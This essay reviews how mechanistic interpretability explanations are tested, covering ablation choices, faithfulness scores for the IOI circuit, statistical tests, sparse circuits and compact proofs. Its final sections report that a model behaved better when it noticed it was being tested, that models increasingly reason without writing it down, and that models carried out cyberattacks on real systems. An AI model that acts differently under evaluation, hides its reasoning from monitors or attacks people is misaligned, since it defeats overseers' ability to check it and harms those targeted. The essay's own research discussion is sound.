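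They also used the explanation to predict when the model would make mistakes. If it finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. To test this, they added a sentence to each prompt. In one where John gives Mary some milk, for example, they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the giving, so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

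This is good evidence for the central claim about duplicates, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. It is also weak evidence about the individual heads, since any mechanism that detects repeated names would probably make the same mistake.

### Six choices behind one score

By 2024 researchers had published faithfulness scores for several circuits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how these scores came about. They listed six choices that a researcher has to make before disabling anything:

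- How finely to divide the network, for example into whole layers, heads, neurons or sparse features.
- Whether to replace a node's whole output, the value on one edge, or the value on one complete path from input to output.
- What to put in as the replacement: zeros, a mean, noise, or the value from another prompt.
- Whether to do this at every token position or only at some.
- Whether to start from a normal prompt and damage it, or start from a corrupted prompt and repair it.
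- Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Their example options allow $4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 384$ combinations, though not all would make sense. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. The table shows four of these choices.

| Study | Parts | Level | Replacement | Token positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
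| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Normal prompt | All |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Normal prompt | Some |
| IOI | Heads | Node | Mean | Some |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted prompt | All |
| Python documentation | Heads | Node | Normal prompt | All |
| Greater-Than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | All |
| Which sport an athlete plays | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | Some |

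The first, second and fifth studies restored the circuit in a corrupted run, while the others damaged everything outside the circuit in a normal run. These methods aren't equivalent. If a researcher restores a circuit's nodes in a corrupted run, the restored values can reach later parts of the network through connections that the circuit doesn't include. Damaging everything outside the circuit can block those connections, provided the researcher works with edges and not whole nodes.

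### The IOI circuit under other tests

Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit, changing one choice at a time. The original test replaced whole heads with their mean output, at the token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Three changes had a systematic effect:

- Replacing edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Using the values from individual three-name sentences, instead of a mean over many of them, gave lower scores. The difference was clear for nodes but not statistically significant for edges.
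- Replacing values at every token position gave lower scores.

Some combinations give the circuit a score above 100%, which means it favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Others give it a score below 0%, which means it favours the wrong name. Miller and colleagues were most worried by the test with edges and specified positions. This test most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim, because they had described the circuit as a set of connections, yet the circuit's median score on it was well over 100%. Presumably the test had removed connections that work against the right answer.

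Variengien's causal scrubbing experiments also removed connections outside the circuit, and gave 50% and 22%. The two sets of experiments took their replacement values from different kinds of sentence, which may explain part of the gap, but it isn't clear how much.

Details that hardly anyone would report also changed the score. The original mean was taken over about seven sentences per template, and using more sentences raised the score. The circuit did better when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary ... John", than when it came second.

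Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then calculated a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The first method gives

$$\frac{3 + 1.5}{4 + 0.5} = 100\%,$$

but the second gives $(75\% + 300\%)/2 = 187.5\%$. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right name have a tiny denominator, so they can dominate the average. On a few prompts the circuit's score was in the tens of thousands of percent.

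Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case too. Scheurer and others had described this cancellation problem for causal scrubbing a year earlier.

The study didn't test causal scrubbing. It described path-level replacement as a key part of that "rigorous" approach, but left out all such experiments because they are often intractable, so its results don't show whether a causal scrubbing score would be any more stable. Causal scrubbing fixes some of the six choices in advance, including the type of replacement, but leaves others open, such as how finely to divide the network.

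### A wrong answer key

Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC had recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers when it replaced activations with zeros, but not when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts. That result had looked like evidence against resampling.

In the model that calculates the share of "x" symbols, an attention head reads each token's position directly from the input. Token positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, and ACDC correctly removes the connection. Replacing it with zero removes the position information and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which matches the result of the zero-ablation test.

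When Miller and colleagues used the answer key that fits corrupted prompts, ACDC and the two other search methods they tried recovered both circuits perfectly. The earlier result is therefore not evidence against resampling. Either answer key can be right, depending on whether the researcher counts working out token positions as part of the task. Similarly, someone who wants an IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all should use zeros, and someone who takes that for granted should use means.

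This argument explains why the scores disagree, but it also weakens them. If each ablation defines its own task, a score such as "87% faithful" is incomplete without a description of the test.

### Testing circuits against chance

A percentage is also hard to judge without knowing what a bad circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried to solve this with standard statistics in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They tested six circuits that researchers often use as benchmarks: the two from compiled transformers, plus induction, IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation circuit.

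Their first three tests were deliberately strict:

- Equivalence. On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as to score below it. The circuit passes if the data are consistent with a probability between 40% and 60%.
- Independence. With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the network's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score on it.
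- Minimality. Removing any one edge should matter more than removing an edge that doesn't belong there. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The compiled circuits behaved as expected. None of the four circuits from trained networks passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the Python circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed neither.

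The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores 5 points too high on half the prompts and 5 points too low on the rest passes. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the null hypothesis isn't rejected, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests would pass a bad circuit.

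The IOI circuit failed a different minimality test from the one used in 2022, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Wang and colleagues checked that each head has some effect, while Shi and colleagues compared each connection with irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little change in faithfulness. The Greater-Than result fits with ACDC, which had kept only about a quarter of the manual circuit's edges.

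Two further tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of it. These results are much easier to interpret than a percentage of logit difference. They show that the IOI circuit, whatever its flaws, is too faithful to have been found by luck.

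The last test, which measured how much damage removing a circuit does, was less reliable. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing every value in the model did less damage than replacing only the circuit's values. This strange result occurred when the replacements came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

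None of these tests evaluates claims about what a node computes. Shi and colleagues list causal scrubbing as a formalism for measuring faithfulness, alongside early work on causal abstraction, but they describe their own approach as closest to that of Wang and colleagues.

### A shared benchmark and a proposed standard

One remedy for scores that depend on the test is for everyone to use the same test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) has standard tasks for judging two kinds of result: circuits, and the places where a model keeps particular variables. The second kind is closer to what causal scrubbing tests, because the researcher has to say what information a part of the network holds. A shared benchmark makes methods comparable by fixing the choices that Miller and colleagues listed, but it can't show that the choices it fixes are the right ones.

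Researchers still haven't settled how to evaluate explanations. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call for standard protocols and criticize cherry-picked examples, missing baselines and explanations that persuade people without being faithful. They propose judging every method on five criteria: whether its importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour it covers, how stable its results are, whether the parts it identifies are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation.

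Several of their formulas are familiar. Their sufficiency score is the performance with everything outside the circuit replaced, divided by normal performance, which is essentially how the IOI circuit got its 87%. For methods that reconstruct a network's activations, they recommend

$$\frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}},$$

which has the same form as Redwood's performance recovered, with an ablated model in place of shuffled labels as the zero point. It has the same weakness too, because a destructive ablation raises the loss at the zero point and so inflates the score.

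Papers also use "completeness" in different senses, so two papers that report high completeness may not mean the same thing. In the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it keeps matching the model as parts are removed from both. Barez and colleagues use the word for the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness.

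The framework from Barez and colleagues includes one test of content, in which a researcher swaps activations between inputs with different behaviours and checks whether the output changes accordingly. This test resembles Geiger's interchange interventions more than causal scrubbing. Barez and colleagues admit that any pass mark may be arbitrary and that running all five evaluations could take too many resources for large studies.

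### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They did this to show that a standard analysis can produce false positives when it runs thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

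Their remedy is to run the method on the real network and on a set of randomised copies, then compare the results. If $B$ is the number of random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

The test used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A result is significant at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20.

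One experiment compared probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read some property from a network's activations, on BERT and on randomly weighted networks. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better. A probe can evidently do well using information about the words themselves, some of which remains in the activations of a randomly weighted network.

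The experiments didn't include circuits, though the same test would work with a faithfulness score in place of a probe's accuracy. Conmy and colleagues had already done something similar when they ran ACDC on a network with shuffled weights. Three of the salmon paper's researchers also published a 2025 analysis of EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching for edges. They treated the circuit it finds as a statistical estimate, which varies. The salmon paper describes circuits in general as sensitive to minor experimental choices.

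Méloux and colleagues think randomised networks catch only the crudest errors. They see the deeper problem as evidence that often fits more than one explanation. If two pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit with either one will look faithful, and no amount of data will distinguish the two circuits. Wang and colleagues introduced completeness for this case.

Méloux and colleagues don't discuss causal scrubbing in the paper, but one form of randomisation they suggest is shuffling labels, which Redwood also used. Redwood set the zero point of its scale at the average loss on shuffled labels. A significance test would also use the spread of results, which shows how easily a score could arise by chance, but not how much of the behaviour an explanation covers.

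### Precise estimates of the wrong thing

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* adds error margins to scores like these. A standard margin is valid only if the researcher sets the number of trials beforehand, but in practice people watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Asiaee uses margins that remain valid however often someone checks the score, including a version that narrows faster when the results vary little. On the IOI task, with 2,000 trials, the simpler margin was about ±7 percentage points and the one that narrows faster was about ±0.5.

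Asiaee ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored a circuit's activations from the normal prompts, and measured how much of the correct behaviour this recovered. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2%, and the three name mover heads alone recovered 96.4%.

The three name mover heads come at the end of the process, and their output already contains the answer. Copying that output into another run restores the answer, whatever mechanism produced it. The experiment establishes that these heads pass on the right name, but it doesn't test how the model found that name, so it isn't enough to conclude that three heads explain IOI.

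This version of the metric also limits each prompt's score to between 0% and 100%. If a circuit scores 160% on one prompt and 40% on another, the plain average is a perfect 100%, but the limited average is 70%. The limit removes some of the cancellation that troubled Miller and colleagues, but it also hides scores above 100%.

Margins don't help researchers choose the test. In a separate experiment on a small image classifier, Asiaee compared a network with a compressed version of it by swapping hidden values between images. The two agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't show that it is the right quantity. Asiaee also mentions causal scrubbing as a test that could use such margins, and classifies it as either a check on a simplified model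 or a measurement of which components matter, depending on the score.

### How large is an ablation?

Most of these studies treat an ablation as something that either happens or doesn't. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure its strength. They studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. They paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and placed any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

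$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces the activation with the one for the other statement.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and we ablate it while the model reads the true one. The midpoint is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4.

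- Zero ablation gives a dose of −2. It doesn't remove the signal but reverses it, and twice as strongly as the false statement would.
- If the neuron's average over the dataset is 4.5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.25, close to neutral. For a pair with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same mean gives 2.5, which makes the original signal stronger.
- Resampling gives about +1 if the replacement comes from a true statement and about −1 if it comes from a false one.

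Each method delivers a different dose on every prompt, and the researcher doesn't choose it. In the experiments, mean ablation delivered doses as large as 5.1.

This matters for backup heads, which have complicated the IOI circuit from the start. Ahmad and colleagues found that many later parts of the network respond to the dose in a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is the part's contribution to the verdict. Suppose its own contribution is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, $E$ is −2, so the part works against the verdict. Neutralising the neuron changes $E$ to +1. A researcher who tried only the ablation would think the part had switched on to repair the damage, when it was only responding to its input in the usual way.

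Of 81 neurons and similar units that the main neurons could influence, 68 fitted the law, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma$. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention fitted it, all with a negative $\gamma$, and three didn't. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup comes from a connection already active in the intact model, but they don't rule out that some parts elsewhere switch on only after an ablation.

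They cite causal scrubbing only as one source of activation patching, but their scale can also describe it. A hypothesis that a node represents whether a statement is true implies that a replacement from any other true statement will give a dose close to +1. For a node that is unimportant under the hypothesis, the program draws doses from the whole range, and none of them should matter. Causal scrubbing therefore still does not control the doses, but for the important nodes the hypothesis at least predicts what they should be.

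### One circuit, many scores

Researchers have now run more of these tests on the IOI circuit than on any other, and the results differ so much that the tests hardly seem to measure the same thing.

| Researchers | Test | Share of the behaviour kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mean-ablate heads outside the 26-head circuit | 87% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mean-ablate heads outside the naive 13-head circuit | Within 3% of the full model |
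| Miller and colleagues | Replace edges outside the circuit, at specified positions | Median well over 100% |
| Variengien | Scrub the connections between heads, leaving MLP routes intact | 50% |
| Variengien | Scrub everything except direct connections between heads | 22% |
| Asiaee | Restore only the three name movers in a corrupted run | 96% |

Some of the variation in scores is legitimate because the tests measure different things. Restoring three heads shows that they pass on the answer, while scrubbing the connections checks whether the proposed routes are enough to produce it. But a reader who sees only "faithfulness: 96%" can't tell how weak a claim the score supports.

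The newer work has made scores easier to interpret by adding error margins, which show whether a difference between two circuits is more than noise, and comparisons with random circuits or networks, which show what score a worthless explanation would get. Redwood's scores had no published error margins and no comparison with random hypotheses, which is partly why Shlegeris was uncertain how to read a middling score. The new statistics still don't resolve the harder question of how much of a mechanism someone has understood, because a circuit can beat every random circuit and still have half its edges wrong.

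Researchers took up the call for quantitative tests, but there is little sign that causal scrubbing was the main cause. The IOI metrics predate it, although they came from the same organisation. Shi and colleagues name the IOI paper and ACDC as the work closest to theirs, and the salmon paper follows the example of neuroscience and psychology. Miller and colleagues built their study around the kinds of ablation that other researchers already used.

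The stronger connections are personal and indirect. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of causal scrubbing, also co-wrote the paper with Shi, and he and Lawrence Chan gave Miller and colleagues feedback. Shi and colleagues took their experimental set-up from ACDC, which causal scrubbing inspired. Some of Redwood's influence reached the later tests through ACDC, but ACDC had already left out the claims about what each part computes, and the tests built on it left them out too.

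## Causal scrubbing as a standard that later work falls short of

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI's researchers returned to claims about what each part of a circuit computes, which ACDC had left out. They wrote that full confidence in a circuit would ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing. They admitted that their own circuits don't meet that standard and defended the easier test they had used.

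### A network built to be explained

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every channel (a channel is one number in the residual stream), so a concept is often spread across many neurons and channels. OpenAI's team made this spreading harder by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

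The models were trained on Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, roughly the loss of a model that gives the right token a probability of 86%. The program learned an on-off mask for every node and held each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data. Each node is a single neuron or channel, so the circuits are much finer-grained than circuits of attention heads.

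At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss on Python code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

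This circuit is about as clear as any found in a trained language model, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. The loss target is also a little lenient. Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the program rescales and shifts their final logits before measuring the loss. The team wasn't sure this is justified in general. Redwood made no such correction for its parenthesis classifier, whose overconfident mistakes raised its loss after scrubbing.

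### Interchangeable values and irrelevant values

OpenAI's researchers drew heavily on causal scrubbing and split it into two conditions:

- Interchangeability: if two values of a node supposedly mean the same thing, swapping them shouldn't affect performance.
- Irrelevance: if a node supposedly doesn't matter, any value it takes on the training data should do as a replacement.

Their circuits met the interchangeability condition for some tasks but not others. In early experiments, for which they give no scores, the irrelevance condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

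They tested part of the interchangeability condition by making each node either on or off. If a neuron represents "this token is inside a string", it should matter whether the neuron is on, but not how strongly. They put a step function at every node, which replaces each activation with whichever of two fixed values, $\ell$ or $r$, is closer. With $\ell = 0$ and $r = 8$, for example, activations of 5 and 11 both become 8, and an activation of 3 becomes 0. The program started with the ordinary activations, gradually replaced them with the two-valued ones, and then measured the loss on the task.

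Many tasks survived this, though the results were noisy. Models tended to do better when they had more total parameters and the same number of nonzero weights. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also helped. Reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but also makes their nodes less like switches, so interpretability can't depend only on circuit size.

Turning nodes into switches is easier than causal scrubbing in some ways and harder in others. It is easier partly because it doesn't test the label. A neuron labelled "inside a string" could actually be on after any quotation mark and still work as a switch. It is also easier because the program chooses $\ell$ and $r$ to suit the network. If a neuron's "on" values range from 5 to 11 and some inputs need at least 6, a switch that always gives 8 when on works every time, but causal scrubbing would sometimes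 insert a 5 and fail.

It is harder because some nodes have more than two meanings. One node in the circuit for counting brackets has distinct values for being outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list, and a switch can't represent all three. Causal scrubbing could test the three-way claim by swapping values only within each group.

### Does the defence of mean ablation hold?

Redwood had objected that mean ablation can put a network into unnatural states, affect the score unpredictably, and remove variation the network relies on. OpenAI's researchers answered each objection.

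They replied that unnatural states matter only if the circuit depends on nodes outside it, and that even then these states should hurt the circuit's performance much more often than they help it. If so, mean ablation would err on the safe side by making a circuit look worse than it is.

But their own early result suggests that the circuits do depend on the other nodes, because otherwise sampled values would work about as well as averages. Suppose a circuit puts the right token 1.1 ahead of the wrong one, and each of 100 other nodes adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. Mean ablation sets their total contribution to 0, so the circuit is always right. If the program samples each node separately, their total is typically about 1 in either direction, and the circuit is wrong about 14% of the time.

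A defender could reply that separate sampling creates noise that doesn't exist in the real network. For example, two nodes that always cancel would no longer cancel. Redwood reduced this problem by using the same input for all the unimportant values that feed into one place, but OpenAI's statement of the irrelevance condition doesn't specify this. The gap between sampling and averaging therefore doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong, but it shows that averaging hides something the explanation leaves out.

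The claim that unnatural states usually do harm is plausible for a circuit chosen at random, but the pruning program optimises its masks under mean ablation and runs 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to tune its settings. If a few unnatural combinations happen to help, this search is likely to find them. Conmy and colleagues had already seen learned masks partly rebuild a behaviour from a network with shuffled weights. Scoring the finished circuits with sampled values would show how much the search gained from unnatural combinations.

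In response to the concern about unpredictable scores, OpenAI's researchers said that mean ablation probably adds noise and lowers the interpretability score on average, and is unlikely to inflate it. The IOI circuit is a partial counterexample, because its score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced the average with values from individual sentences and changed nothing else. OpenAI's circuits are different enough that the same may not be true of them.

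To deal with lost variation, OpenAI's researchers also deleted each circuit from the intact model and checked that performance collapsed. This rules out circuits that do nothing, but it can still pass the wrong one. In Redwood's example, a network uses modules M1 and M2, with M3 as a backup for M2. If setting M2 to its average effectively turns it off, pruning can return M1 and M3. Deleting both from the intact model makes performance collapse because M1 is gone, so the wrong circuit passes. Deleting only M3 would reveal the mistake, because the intact model doesn't use it. The OpenAI researchers wrote only that their check makes the problem less likely.

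Their best argument is against a different method, patching between matched prompts. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the name in place and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Averages over the training data erase the name and reveal that part. Values sampled from the training data would also erase it, so the argument supports using a broad dataset but doesn't favor averages over causal scrubbing.

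### From a sample to a proof

A program that samples swaps may never draw the one that would expose a false explanation. Asiaee (2026) offers a partial remedy, which is to concentrate the sampling on interventions that look likely to fail, then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose an explanation fails on 1% of interventions. Ordinary sampling would find about two failures in 200 trials. If the program uses half the trials to test suspected failures, it finds about 100, and after weighting, the estimated failure rate is still 1%. Researchers get many more failures to study and a valid error margin. However, the estimate is still an average, and the method works only if researchers have some idea of where to look.

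A proof covers every case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[f(x)\big] \geq b$$

They describe such a proof as a "pessimal ablation". It has to assume that the unexplained parts take the most damaging values, rather than average or randomly drawn ones.

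Their networks have one layer with one attention head and pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

Even without an explanation, someone could prove the accuracy by running the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. The explanation shortens the proof. A head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push its output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. For the list 9, 40, 17, 23, someone need only check lists that keep 40 as the largest number and 23 as the last, with the other places filled using only 40, 23 and one of either 9 or 17. If the network gets all of these right, it also gets the original right.

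Gross and colleagues averaged these results over 151 trained networks:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding error terms | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

Checking only the smaller set of lists cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For lists of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, while the shorter proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

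### What a proof adds and what it costs

A false explanation can score 100% in causal scrubbing if its errors cancel out. Errors can't inflate the result of a proof this way, because anything the explanation omits can only lower the bound that the proof guarantees. A bad explanation therefore gives a bound that is true but too low to be useful.

Proofs also penalize vague explanations, which causal scrubbing never managed to do. A proof that runs the network on every input explains as little as a causal scrubbing hypothesis that copies the whole network, but it is enormously long, so researchers can judge an explanation by the length of its proof as well as the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for good interpretability explanations, treats proof length as a measure of simplicity and the bound as a measure of accuracy. Gross and colleagues found some evidence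 that faithfulness matters separately. Among proofs of the same type that assumed the attention scores depend only on a number's size, the bounds were tighter for networks where this assumption was closer to the truth.

The drawback is that small errors add up. In the earlier example with 100 nodes, each adding or subtracting 0.1, a proof has to cover the case where all of them subtract. Their total is then −10, which outweighs the circuit's lead of 1.1, so the guaranteed accuracy is zero unless someone can prove that the nodes don't combine this way.

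Gross and colleagues ran into this problem. When they simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of those errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. Causal scrubbing doesn't need one, because it uses sampling to measure what usually happens. This is a serious advantage for deep networks, where errors can compound across many layers.

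The experiments also used networks with no MLPs, and the proofs produced no new insight into how those networks work. The authors planned to extend the approach to a one-layer network with an MLP, and *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the same methodology. A proof about a network with dozens of layers would first need a far more complete explanation of such a network than anyone has found.

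Compact proofs are closely related to causal scrubbing. Lawrence Chan led the writing of the paper, and ARC funded the project. The paper cites causal scrubbing both for the kind of claim it proves and for the use of ablation to judge explanations. It suggests that future work might replace worst-case analysis with ARC's heuristic estimates of the typical case, which would bring the method back towards causal scrubbing.

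### Judging an explanation by what it lets people do

Researchers can also ask whether an explanation is useful. OpenAI described a bracket-counting circuit that a model uses to finish a Python list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for `]]`. OpenAI used this explanation to predict two ways to fool the model.

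Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A flat list of 10 tokens with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested one with two has 0.2, so the model gets both right. An average has two obvious weaknesses:

- Stray brackets: a comment before the flat list adds five tokens, two of them unmatched opening brackets. The average becomes 3/15, or 0.2, and the model wrongly predicts `]]`.
- Long lists: the nested list grows to 20 tokens with no more opening brackets. The average falls to 0.1, and the model wrongly predicts `]`.

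Both attacks worked. The second also worked on the full sparse model, and on dense models of similar ability.

This is strong evidence that the model averages, because few people would have guessed the second weakness from the model's normal behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the particular nodes in the circuit. The researchers knew the circuit was incomplete, because they had removed a later layer that does largely the same job and rescaled a node to compensate, and nobody had traced the circuit in the dense models that the attack also fooled. So an explanation can evidently be useful without being faithful to the network.

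Usefulness has become the main standard at some leading labs. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically. Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, co-wrote it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, partly because it had become better at noticing when it was being tested. Without needing a circuit, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with noticing tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

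### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The team also has more urgent problems. Models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch less misbehavior. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking".

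One of the newer tools is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than without it.

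Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful. In principle, the two models could come to use a phrase in a way that reconstructs the activation but misleads a human reader, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. Lindsey considers tools that translate activations into text useful enough for monitoring, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

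### The case for still measuring faithfulness

Usefulness is easiest to measure when someone can check the answer. Researchers can see whether a model closes a bracket correctly, and when they plant a bad behaviour, they know whether an agent has found it. There is usually no such check for a monitor that is meant to detect hidden misalignment. If the monitor detects nothing, the model may be harmless or the monitor may be measuring the wrong thing. Success on planted cases helps only if the real cases resemble them.

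A useful result can also have the wrong explanation. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5 revealed bad behaviour, but the 8% figure reflects how the model behaves without awareness of being tested only if that direction represents such awareness. If removing it also made the model generally less careful, some of the 8% would be a side effect. Méloux and colleagues stress that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so a plausible explanation is not much reassurance.

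Researchers could test just the claim a tool depends on, much as the maze study tested only whether certain channels track the cheese. This wouldn't require a full causal scrubbing of a frontier model, which nobody knows how to do. For a natural language autoencoder, they could swap two activations with equivalent descriptions and see whether the model behaves the same way. For the direction in Sonnet 4.5, they could swap the model's value along it between prompts that seem equally like tests. If the behaviour changes a lot, the direction carries something besides awareness of being tested.
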